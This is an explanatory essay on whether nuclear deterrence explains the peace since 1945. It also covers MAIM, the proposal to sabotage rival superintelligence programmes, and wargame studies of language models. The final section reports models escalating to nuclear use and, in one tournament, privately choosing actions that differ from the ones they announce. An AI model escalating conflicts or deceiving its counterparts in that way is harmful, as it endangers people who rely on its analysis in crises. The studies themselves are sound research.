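Nuclear deterrence can be worth its risks only if it has prevented great wars, and the main evidence that it has is the absence of such a war since 1945. In 1986, the American historian John Lewis Gaddis named the period since 1945 the Long Peace. In a passage that International Policy Digest quotes, he wrote that the Cold War had produced the longest stability among the great powers in the twentieth century. He meant only that they had not fought each other, and E-International Relations notes that he himself wondered whether "peace" was a fair word for decades of devastating smaller wars.

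### Korea and other problems of counting

Even Gaddis's narrow claim depends on how one treats Korea, where American and Chinese troops fought a full-scale war from late 1950 to July 1953. China did not yet have the bomb, so this was not a war between two nuclear powers. But the Correlates of War, the standard dataset on wars since 1816, classifies China as a major power from 1950, and if Korea counts as a war between major powers, the peace began in 1953. Siverson and Ward (2002), in *The Long Peace*, point out that some writers avoided this problem by leaving China out.

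After the first Soviet nuclear test, Soviet pilots secretly fought American aircraft over Korea. The US government knew but kept quiet, because publicity would have created pressure to retaliate. The dataset that Reiter (2020) describes in *Only the Dead and the Future of War* counts the Soviet Union as a participant in the war, but the Correlates of War dataset does not. On that view, two nuclear powers fought each other within two years of both having the bomb.

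Siverson and Ward also doubt that the peace was unusual. The United States and the Soviet Union had never fought a war with each other before 1945 either. Between 1816 and 2000, about a third of the years that pairs of major powers spent at peace began a run of at least 42 peaceful years, the length of the Cold War as Siverson and Ward date it. This shows that a long peace between two particular powers is ordinary, but not that a long peace among all the major powers is. The count also gives great weight to a few pairs, since Britain and France's 125 years without a war contain 84 overlapping runs of 42 years.

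Their comparison with 1871 to 1913 is more telling. Each period had one war between major powers, the Russo-Japanese War in the earlier period and the Korean War in the later one. But the earlier period had an average of about 20 pairs of major powers that could have fought, against about 12 between 1947 and 2000. By this measure, the earlier peace was more impressive, even without nuclear weapons.

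### Whether there is anything to explain

If great-power wars break out at random, once every T years on average, the chance of 81 years without one is e^(−81/T). That chance is 13% if T is 40 years and 4% if T is 25 years. Starting the count in 1953 instead of 1945 raises these figures only to 16% and 5%.

Sceptics add that people notice long peaces only after they have happened. *Forecasting* (2020) compares this to the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. It quotes a Victorian writer who called the nearly forty years of peace before the Crimean War "unparalleled". If wars come every 40 years on average, a 500-year record has about an 89% chance of containing an 81-year peace. But this objection is weaker against the claim about nuclear weapons. The bomb's invention fixes the starting date at 1945, so the relevant figure is the 13% chance that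 the 81 years from then would pass without a war.

The computer scientist Aaron Clauset published the best-known test in 2018 and explained its method in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset 2019). He studied the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 that killed at least 1,000 people in battle. One began every 1.9 years on average. Their sizes roughly followed a power law, in which most wars are small but a few are thousands of times larger. He classed the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, as large. Large wars began every 6.2 years on average up to 1939, and every 12.8 years from 1940.

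Clauset then simulated histories in which the chance of a war being large never changed. Each kept the real starting dates of the 95 wars but gave every war a size drawn at random from the real list. In 62% of these histories, some stretch of at least 64 years was as free of large wars as 1940–2003. The postwar pattern would have to continue for about another 100 years after 2003 before it could be statistically distinguished from luck. In the Nautilus interview *Here's Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, he gave a range of 100 to 140 years and said that a model including who fought and why might shorten that time.

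The 62% figure covers quiet stretches anywhere in the record. If we look only at the last 64 years and scatter the 24 large wars at random over the whole period, five or fewer fall in those years about 10% of the time, which is still not strong evidence of a change. But a test that needs 160 years of data to detect a halving in the frequency of large wars can't rule out a change after only 60 years.

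Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected 565 conflicts since AD 1 that killed more than 3,000 people, civilians included, and added mass killings by rulers such as Stalin and Mao. Conflicts that killed more than 5 million came 93 years apart on average, but the gaps varied enormously. A few quiet decades are therefore very weak evidence of a change, and Cirillo and Taleb conclude that the data support neither a change nor its absence. They also estimate that the true average size of wars is at least one and a half times the recorded average, because the largest possible wars have not happened yet.

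The political scientist Bear Braumoeller counted wars that engulfed the whole system of great powers. According to the Mershon Center's *An End to War?*, he found about two a century over the past 500 years, or a 2% chance each year. At that rate, peace would have to last 150 years before luck became an unlikely explanation, since the chance of going that long without such a war is about 5%. Braumoeller also looked at how often countries use force against each other. The number of times they do so rises after the First World War, but so does the number of countries. When he divided by the number of pairs of countries with any plausible reason to fight, he found essentially no change in 200 years.

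Braumoeller's findings about escalation are gloomier. In the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), he estimates a 2% chance that a war with 1,000 battle deaths becomes as devastating to its participants as the First World War. A reviewer for PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, accepted that countries start conflicts about as often as before but thought Braumoeller's case for an unchanging distribution of war sizes was weak.

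The table shows that the chance of such a long peace depends heavily on which kind of war is counted. The last column is calculated from the average gaps between wars, assuming that wars occur at random. The first row comes from the political scientist Jack Levy, who put the chance of 44 years without a great-power war at 0.5%.

| Kind of war | Based on | Average gap | Chance of 81 years without one |
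|---|---|---|---|
| Any war between great powers, past five centuries | Levy's estimate | 8 years | Under 0.01% |
| Any war between major powers, 1816–1945 | Siverson and Ward | 14 years | 0.4% |
| War across the whole great-power system | Mershon Center | 50 years | 20% |
| Conflict killing more than 5 million | Cirillo and Taleb | 93 years | 42% |
| War with as many battle deaths as the Second World War | Clauset | 161 years | 60% |

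It is unsurprising that there has been no world war since 1945, but very surprising that there has been no war between great powers. The first two rows somewhat exaggerate how surprising this is, because wars between great powers come in clusters. The 1816–1945 list includes four between 1853 and 1871, and two border battles between Japan and the Soviet Union in 1938 and 1939.

Some researchers have found changes in the distribution of war sizes. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, searched for shifts without assuming any date in advance. They found them around 1910 and 1950 and, less consistently, in the 1830s and 1994. Their data include civil wars, and the dates alone don't show whether the world after 1950 was calmer than before 1910 or only calmer than in the years between. Jacobs and Chen (2026), in *Pi-Change*, found breaks at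 1913 and 1946 in the same data, but they had set their algorithm to favour dates near 1914 and 1939, so their result adds little independent support. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) lists 1950 and 1965 as other proposed dates for the change in wars between states.

The choice of units also affects whether researchers find a decline in war. In *On the decline of war*, Spagat and van Weezel divide deaths by world population to estimate how likely a random person is to die in war. Fagan and colleagues report that Spagat and van Weezel found a decline after the Second World War for some definitions of a large war. Clauset objects that population has grown so fast that dividing by it nearly always produces a decline.

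None of these statistics directly tests nuclear deterrence. The Iran-Iraq war of the 1980s counts against the Long Peace in Clauset's data, though neither country had nuclear weapons. If nuclear weapons had cut great-power wars from one every 40 years to one every 200, the chance of 81 years without such a war would have been 67% instead of 13%. Because that is about five times as likely, the 81-year record is modest evidence for deterrence, but it supports any other cause that began around 1945 equally well.

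### The rival explanations

Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that the bomb keeps the peace by making clear how destructive a war would be. A government may misjudge who would win a conventional war, but it can hardly fail to see that a nuclear war could destroy it. Since a few surviving warheads are enough to deter an attack, he expected new nuclear powers to be just as cautious and thought that a slow spread of the weapons might be good. Jervis agreed in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) that nuclear weapons make governments cautious. Like Brodie, he thought the most important change was that winning a war no longer protected a country from destruction.

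John Mueller argued in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that the peace would have held without the bomb. The leaders of 1945 had just been through a catastrophic war and could see that a third world war would be ruinous even with conventional weapons. The victors were also fairly content with what they had, and Soviet doctrine favoured revolution abroad over a direct attack on the West. Mueller compared the bomb's added effect to the difference between jumping from the fifth floor and jumping from the fiftieth. The higher jump is more frightening, but hardly anyone content with life would choose either.

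Jervis replied that leaders can hope to win a conventional war quickly and with few losses, as Germany did against France in 1940. The memory of the First World War had also failed to prevent the Second. Mueller answered that almost nobody in Europe except Hitler wanted the second war, which makes it poor evidence about ordinary leaders. That may be true, but peace would then depend on no similar leader taking power, and fear of nuclear retaliation might restrain even such a leader.

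Gaddis thought several causes had kept the peace together, including nuclear weapons, spy satellites and the simplicity of a world with two main powers. Foreign Affairs quotes his remark that nations had "lucked into" this system without anyone designing it. Others credit trade, democracy or American alliances. Each explanation predicts peace between a different set of countries, so exceptions can help to show which explanations hold up.

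| Explanation | Where it predicts peace | Awkward fact |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Between countries that can both retaliate | The superpowers avoided war before the Soviet Union could strike American cities |
| Aversion to war after 1945 | Wherever people remember or have learned what great wars cost, with or without the bomb | Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 |
| Trade | Between countries that would lose valuable business | The superpowers traded very little with each other |
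| Alliances and American power | Inside each alliance, with more danger between rival blocs | NATO and the Warsaw Pact never fought each other |

Trade is the weakest explanation for the peace between the superpowers during the Cold War. Gaddis thought that needing little from each other helped them avoid war, and Britain and Germany traded heavily before they went to war in 1914. *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* repeated an earlier analysis of trade and alliances, using war as the outcome instead of smaller disputes. It found no effect, but wars are so rare that the analysis could have missed one.

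Alliances explain a different part of the peace. France and West Germany stopped being rivals before France had nuclear weapons, and West Germany never got them, so nuclear deterrence between the two can't have been the reason. Braumoeller thinks international orders such as the American-led one keep peace among their members but raise the risk of war with outsiders. If he is right, the lack of a war between the two Cold War blocs is harder to explain without nuclear weapons.

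The first years after 1945 support Mueller's view that nuclear weapons were not needed to keep the peace, because the superpowers did not fight over the Berlin blockade of 1948, when only the United States had the bomb. However, the American bomb may have restrained Stalin, and fear of the Soviet army may have restrained Washington. Exhaustion after the Second World War could also explain the peace in those years, but not in the seventy that followed.

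The war in Ukraine counts against Mueller's theory. In *“Pax Americana” Is a Myth* (2020), he attributed the decline of international war to a growing aversion to it and called fears of an assertive Russia exaggerated. Two years later Russia, where memories of the Second World War are as intense as anywhere, began the largest war in Europe since 1945. Russia has been careful to avoid open combat with NATO, which fits nuclear deterrence. But NATO's conventional forces were also much stronger than Ukraine's, so this is only moderate evidence that nuclear weapons deterred Russia.

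Aversion to war is hard to measure separately from peace. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) tried to do so by tracking the word "anti-war" in books, at the suggestion of the psychologist Steven Pinker, who believes that violence has declined. But the analysis assumes that vocabulary and battle deaths changed at the same time, which is part of what needs to be found out.

Nuclear weapons probably made leaders more careful than the memory of the Second World War alone would have, especially in crises such as the Cuban missile crisis. The wars between India and Pakistan are evidence for this, because they became smaller after both countries had the bomb, and neither trade nor memory of the world war explains that change well. It is much less certain how many great wars nuclear weapons prevented, and the number could be zero.

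### The nuclear taboo

Fear of retaliation can't explain why nuclear powers have not used nuclear weapons against countries that were unable to retaliate. The United States did not use them in Vietnam or against Iraq in 1991, and the Soviet Union did not use them in Afghanistan. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributed this restraint to a shared norm that using nuclear weapons is illegitimate, whatever the military gain. In 1945 few American officials thought the bomb needed a special justification. By 1953 Eisenhower's secretary of state said the taboo would have to be destroyed, and by 1991 senior officials hardly considered using the bomb.

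There were also practical reasons for restraint. American commanders in Korea saw few good targets, and the United States wanted to save its bombs for a possible war with the Soviet Union. Leaders may have feared setting a precedent that others would follow. A government that weighs such reasons each time is acting out of prudence, because a taboo should make it unwilling to weigh them at all.

Survey experiments suggest that the American public weighs the military benefits of using nuclear weapons. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino (2013) asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional attack on a terrorist group's nuclear laboratory in Syria. About a fifth preferred the nuclear attack when both were equally likely to succeed, and about half did when the nuclear attack was twice as likely to succeed. In a later experiment by Sagan and Valentino (2017), respondents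 chose between continuing a ground war that would kill 20,000 American soldiers and dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. The bomb was preferred by 56% when it would kill 100,000 civilians and by 48% when it would kill 2 million.

These survey answers are strong evidence against a nuclear taboo among ordinary Americans, but presidents and generals decide whether to use the weapons, and they may feel the taboo more strongly. Survey respondents also don't face the consequences of their choice.

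A taboo against using nuclear weapons could explain why nobody has used them since 1945, but it doesn't explain why great powers have avoided conventional war with each other. It may even weaken deterrence, because nuclear weapons would deter nobody if everyone were certain that no government would use them. When Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, it apparently relied on Britain not using its nuclear weapons. The taboo and deterrence can coexist because the taboo seems weakest when a country's survival is at stake, which is when deterrence matters most.

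### Whether states behaved as the theory predicts

Nuclear revolution theory makes predictions about more than war. Jervis expected that once both sides could retaliate, crises would be rare, the side defending the status quo would usually prevail, and more or better weapons would bring little advantage. According to *Just Like Yesterday?*, a review of four books critical of the theory, it also implies that arms races should stop, distant allies and strategic territory should matter less, and states should have less reason to fight over who else gets the bomb.

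Much of this did not happen. The United States quadrupled its missile warheads in the 1970s, when both superpowers could already destroy each other. The historian Francis Gavin emphasizes that it also worked hard to keep even friendly countries from getting the bomb. Mark Bell compared Britain, South Africa and the United States and found that they changed their foreign policies in quite different ways after getting nuclear weapons. In *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), Lieber and Press conclude that great powers still compete much as they did before 1945.

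Their explanation is that mutual vulnerability is hard to achieve and may not last. A small, vulnerable force may also invite an attack once a war has begun. In their view, the small Soviet arsenal of the 1950s made an American attack less likely but would have made a war much worse for the Soviet Union.

Brendan Green makes a similar case about the 1970s in *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), drawing on some 20,000 pages of American archives. He thinks American leaders competed deliberately because they expected to gain from it. A technical lead might reassure allies, give Washington more leverage in a crisis and force Moscow to spend money. Arms control treaties limited the number of missiles, where the United States was at a disadvantage, and left it free to compete on quality. In one of his examples, repeated in *Roundtable XXIII-11* (Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021), defense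 secretary James Schlesinger told his British counterpart that cruise missiles were attractive partly because they made treaties harder to verify.

Defenders of the theory reply that the competition was a mistake. Jervis had already argued this in *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984). On this view, the theory describes what states have reason to do, and states did something else because of pressure from officers and arms makers and because of old habits of thought. Charles Glaser, a defender who reviewed Green's book for the roundtable, thinks Green exaggerates how fragile the nuclear balance was and underestimates the military's influence. But Glaser admits that civilian leaders' steady support for counterforce weapons is still a puzzle. Green answered that the documents repeatedly show civilians making these decisions, and that defenders had mostly assumed the military's influence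 without demonstrating it.

Green has the better evidence on who wanted the weapons. But the weapons may not have brought any advantage, since leaders can be wrong about what is useful. Matthew Kroenig (2013) found that the side with more warheads won nuclear crises more often. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, whose work is also discussed in *Just Like Yesterday?*, found that nuclear superiority helps a state deter others but not compel them. There have been at most a few dozen nuclear crises, and the side with more warheads was usually the United States, which had other advantages too.

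Even if leaders ignored the logic of mutual destruction when they bought weapons, it might still have kept them from war. A government can waste money on thousands of unnecessary missiles without disaster, but a single war could destroy the country, so leaders might have been more careful about going to war than about buying weapons.

The prediction about crises has held up better than the one about arms races. The worst superpower confrontations, over Berlin and Cuba, came before the Soviet Union had a secure second-strike capability. There were fewer serious confrontations after the late 1960s, though the United States put its nuclear forces on alert during the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. Détente and experience may also have helped. But it was often unclear which side was defending the status quo. In the Cuban crisis, Khrushchev could say he was protecting an ally from invasion, while Kennedy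 could say he was reversing a Soviet challenge.

All four critical books accept that major war between nuclear powers has become less likely. *Just Like Yesterday?* argues that the books' own evidence helps to explain why. If weapons are vulnerable and commanders are under pressure to fire early, a conventional war is more likely to turn nuclear by accident, and leaders who know this have another reason to avoid conventional war. This restraint depends on leaders fearing a loss of control, so it would weaken if one side became confident that it could destroy the other's forces.

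China may provide a better test than the Cold War did. For decades it kept a small arsenal, much as Jervis would have advised, but the US Defense Department now expects it to have about 1,500 warheads by 2035. If China only wants to be sure it can retaliate, its buildup should slow once its forces are secure. If it goes on to build many missiles accurate enough to destroy American silos, Green's account will look more convincing.

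## Deterring a rival's superintelligence programme

A nuclear arsenal that can survive an attack gives a rival no reason to hurry, since a first strike would be as suicidal next year as it is today. A superintelligence programme might give rivals a reason to hurry. If the finished system let one country disarm its rivals, or shoot down whatever they fired, that country could win a war without suffering retaliation, so its rivals would have to act before the programme was finished.

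In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, the AI policy researcher Oscar Delaney treats this mainly as a commitment problem, like those that lead to preventive war. The United States could promise not to use superintelligence against China, but once it had the system, nothing would force it to keep the promise.

The temptation to attack depends on what the weaker country expects. Suppose Chinese leaders rate the harm of losing their independence at 100 and of a nuclear war at 1,000. They think an American superintelligence would have a 50% chance of subjugating China, and that sabotage would have an 80% chance of stopping it. Sabotage then reduces the expected harm by 40, so it is worth trying if it carries less than a 4% risk of nuclear war. If they put the chance of subjugation at only 1%, sabotage is worth trying only if that risk is below 0.08%.

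Fearon would probably choose a figure near the lower one. In a paper for Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argued that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes crisis exercises about AGI. Participants who expected the first country with AGI to gain a decisive advantage wanted a more aggressive American response, one that would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

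### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that a state's bid for AI dominance threatens other states whether it succeeds or fails. If it succeeds, that state can dominate the rest, and if the state loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger. They argued that other states will therefore threaten to sabotage such a project, which should discourage anyone from starting one. They called this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

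A threatened state would begin by spying on its rival's programme. It could then covertly interfere with training runs, the long computations that produce an AI model, and move on to more damaging cyberattacks. The most extreme step would be to physically destroy data centres or their power supply, perhaps with missiles. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, adds that AI development is currently easy to attack. Data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months.

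Sabotage without agreed rules could easily escalate, so Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to tell each other which projects they would attack and how far they would go. The clearest trigger they propose is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human researchers. They also want governments to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and to avoid fortifying them in ways that a rival might see as preparation for a bid for dominance. Eventually, inspections and other forms of verification could replace some of the spying.

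Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that this proposal combines a prediction with a recommendation. Someone could accept the prediction that states will sabotage each other's AI and still want to prevent the sabotage.

### How it differs from mutual assured destruction

| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the attack destroys | Cities and most of their people | Training runs, data centres and power supplies |
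| When a state carries out the threat | After a nuclear attack | Before the rival finishes its programme |
| What triggers it | Nuclear explosions, or missiles on their way | A judgment that a project has become too dangerous |
| Whether the victim can recover | Not for decades, if ever | Perhaps within months or years |
| Whether the victim can escape by moving first | No, if enough weapons survive | Yes, if it finishes before the attack |

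A country's submarines could still retaliate after a nuclear attack, but a rival that finished a superintelligence in secret might be able to block the sabotage, so the threat could disappear just when it was most needed. The RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike.

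*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the same contrast mathematically. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

(I + (1 − π)D)/π,

where I is the cost of attacking, D is the damage from retaliation and π is the chance of disarming the enemy. If I is 1 and D is 999, the prize must be worth more than 1,001 when π is 50%, and about 99,000 when π is 1%. A state that waits survives. In the model's AGI race, waiting is no protection. If the leader succeeds, it dominates the state that waited, and if the leader loses control of its AI, both are ruined.

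Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as preemption, like American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and don't accept nuclear deterrence as the standard for judging it. In the terms used above, MAIM is closer to preventive attack. It needs no second strike, and the saboteur doesn't have to be identifiable, because the risk of losing the project is the deterrent. This is a fair answer to critics who only list the differences from MAD. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, while MAIM might require strikes on a country with hundreds or thousands of warheads. The Soviet Union held back from attacking China's nuclear sites in 1969, although China's arsenal was tiny.

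### Seeing the danger in time

A state can't sabotage a programme it hasn't noticed, and it may attack a harmless one by mistake. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives several reasons to expect such errors. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that apparently surprised senior American officials, partly because it had needed much less computing power than they expected. The work is also spread across many laboratories and sites, which makes it harder to monitor. Spying can also make the race worse, because what a state learns about a rival's progress may help it catch up.

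Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real bids for dominance were rare. Suppose one in twenty suspicious projects is a real bid, and analysts flag 90% of the real ones but also 10% of the others. Only about a third of the flagged projects would then be real, and a government that attacked them all would mostly hit ordinary research or commercial services.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that the inspections and regular talks they propose would improve visibility. David Abecassis, who wrote the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM*, worries that an intelligence recursion could take only days or weeks, leaving too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years.

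They also deny that a threat needs a precise red line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Everyone would notice if the grid went down, but an intelligence recursion might begin without anyone outside the laboratory knowing, and perhaps without its managers agreeing that it had begun. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think AI coding agents may already have started an early form of it. Delaney notes that a country could approach the line in small steps, none large enough to justify an attack.

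### Whether losing the programme is enough to deter

A country that races for superintelligence under MAIM may risk only its data centres, whereas an attacker under MAD risks its cities. In an earlier RAND critique, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr argued that halting the race would bring "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack", because either way the country loses its programme. If so, the country has little reason to halt, since the sabotage might fail.

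Suppose sole possession of superintelligence is worth 100 to a government and the programme costs 5. If sabotage can only destroy the programme, the programme is worth pursuing unless sabotage is more than 95% likely to succeed. By contrast, even a small chance of nuclear retaliation can deter an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can help even against a rival determined to race. The rival might choose slower, safer methods to avoid provoking an attack, or divert money from research to protection. If it fortified its data centres and refused to talk, other governments would at least know its intentions. These are reasons to think sabotage would slow a race, which falls short of deterring one.

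A stronger reply would have been that a government that agrees to stop may get its rival to stop too, whereas one whose data centres are destroyed may fall behind a rival that is still working. Delaney expects that if China were frightened enough to attack American AI, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI. Stopping would then do a government much less harm than being sabotaged, as long as each side could check that the other had stopped.

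### Threats that could start a war

The RAND critics worry most that MAIM would make war more likely. Both countries would watch each other's laboratories "with an intensity verging on paranoia", ready to attack over evidence that neither could interpret with confidence. The result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr also doubts the threat is credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

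These criticisms partly conflict, because a threat that nobody believes is unlikely to make a rival shoot first. They fit together better if the lower steps are credible and the higher ones are not. Each government would then feel free to carry out cyberattacks, and its rival could not reliably tell how far the escalation would go.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that seeking total dominance is the aggressive act and that sabotage is a form of self-defence. They argue that attitudes could change as governments come to understand the danger, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. Such a change might make sabotage easier to justify, but it would not stop Washington from treating a missile strike on a data centre in Virginia as an act of war. Their better argument is that escalating in small steps gives both sides time to negotiate. That depends on the victim recognizing a cyberattack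 as a limited warning, when it might be the start of a larger attack.

### Stable and unstable races

Some critics also argue that the game has no stable equilibrium, because the prize is so large that each government will always want to break any mutual restraint. This depends partly on how likely the winner is to lose control of its own AI. Suppose winning alone is worth V, and losing control costs everyone M and happens with probability x. If its rival has stopped, a government should also stop as long as

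x > V/(V + M).

The same fraction sets the highest risk worth running in a nuclear crisis. If losing control is 99 times as bad as winning is good, a 1% risk is enough to make stopping the better choice. Mutual restraint can then last without any threat of sabotage. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, 2026) uses a separate formal model and also concludes that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

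However, if the rival is racing, a government that stops gives up its chance of winning and is still exposed to the rival's mistakes. Racing is then the better choice, so mutual racing is stable too. Each government's decision depends on what it expects the other to do.

If governments estimate that x is below that fraction, restraint will hold only with enforcement, such as inspections backed by a threat of sabotage. Hendrycks and his co-authors fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind a rival.

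### Delaney's estimate

Delaney splits the prediction that MAIM will happen into three claims and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The example has the United States in the lead, though the roles could be reversed.

| Claim | Probability | A reason to believe it | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | 70% | China can spy on American laboratories and see the danger coming | Even superintelligence might not overcome nuclear deterrence |
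| China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% | Governments will take great risks to stay independent | China may fear escalation, or expect to catch up by copying |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance | Washington may think China is bluffing, or move its AI to protected sites |

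Multiplying these gives about 25%. The same figures imply a 17% chance that China seriously damages American AI and the United States does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). Not all of those cases would end in war, but they are uncomfortably likely compared with the cases in which MAIM works.

The 25% also leaves out the most successful kind of deterrence, in which the threat works without being carried out. By Delaney's definition, the second claim is true only if attacks delay American AI. If the United States expected attacks and therefore never raced, China would not need to attack, and the case would not count. The chance that the threat of sabotage prevents an American monopoly could therefore be higher than 25%, even if all three of Delaney's probabilities are right.

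### Resilience and reassurance

Several writers in 2026 proposed making AI programmes harder to attack, which is nearly the reverse of MAIM. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse and protect its AI infrastructure, keep the ability to retaliate, and formally promise not to attack China's AI progress. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend a resilient AI industry and ways to counter new weapons that a rival's AI might produce. An earlier proposal, described in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), is for states to threaten retaliation for attacks on essential AI infrastructure so that rival AI powers could coexist.

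The choice between these approaches depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects thousands of small advances, uneven across fields, many of which would take years to turn into real power. If that is right, a rival will never face a single moment when it has to attack or submit, and protecting data centres removes a temptation to attack them. But if AI that improves itself could produce a decisive lead within months, protecting data centres would leave the rival with no way to stop it. A frightened rival might then attack before the protection was finished.

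*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not use advanced AI to dominate them. The reassurance would only have to last until the strategic situation changed, for example if the adversary caught up. As one possible commitment, Delaney suggests training American AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block attempts to build successors without that rule. The United States might not want to accept this constraint, and China would need a way to verify that the systems had the rule.

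Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would start a war over AI today. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over what looks like harmless research. But they think clear evidence of an intelligence explosion might lead leaders to take the risk, as Kennedy did over Cuba. A race could also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, since Taiwan makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips. They recommend that countries share research on keeping AI under control, as the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

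### What governments have done

There is little sign that either government has adopted MAIM, or considered it closely enough to reject it. Mazarr wrote in early 2026 that neither seemed to be thinking this way. American officials assumed that they were ahead and would stay there, while most Chinese experts saw a gradual competition in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model.

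American leaders talk about a race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI, and President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell some powerful chips to China, which is hard to reconcile with a race for survival. Rendall and colleagues see no clear evidence that China is racing to superintelligence, at least in public, and think much of the talk of a race comes from American companies that would benefit from looser regulation.

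Either country may be preparing sabotage in secret. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that military hackers routinely plan attacks on rivals' data centres. Secret preparations could help a government carry out an attack, but to deter a rival's programme, it would have to let the rival know about the threat.

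## How language models behave in simulated nuclear crises

Officials who judge threats of this kind may get part of their analysis from language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model that summarizes intelligence or drafts a president's options could affect what the president does in a crisis, even though hardly anyone proposes giving a model the authority to launch weapons. Researchers have therefore put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see how they handle nuclear weapons.

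In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Schneider and colleagues (2024) ran wargames with five language models. All five escalated, often unpredictably, and they tended to start arms races. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national-security experts in a US-China crisis game that had no nuclear options. According to Jensen and colleagues, the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when the scenario changed.

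### A tournament between three models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games. The countries resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had 1,944 warheads and 16 army divisions, and the other had 347 warheads and 140 divisions.

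On each turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it would do and privately chose what it would really do. Both sides' actions took effect at the same time. The models had 30 options, ranging from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. The side that chose the more forceful action gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. To imitate the confusion of a real crisis, an accident rule sometimes raised a nuclear-level action by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew about it.

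Nine games could run for up to 40 turns. In the other twelve, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the side that held more territory at the deadline won.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it reached the level of nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
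| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

The top row probably overstates how often the models fired nuclear weapons. It includes accidents and seems to count every action above the first tactical strike on the menu, including two that only threaten the enemy's cities. Still, at least one side reached this level in 20 of the 21 games. Payne concludes that the nuclear taboo did not restrain the models.

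All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but only one launch was clearly deliberate. Gemini chose it on the fourth turn of a scenario that included a warning of an imminent enemy first strike. GPT-5.2 launched the other two. According to the paper's main text, it had chosen a final warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other, and the accident rule raised both to the maximum. According to some footnotes, GPT-5.2 chose all-out war. The main text is more likely to be right, because the choices it reports are one and three steps below the maximum, within the rule's range.

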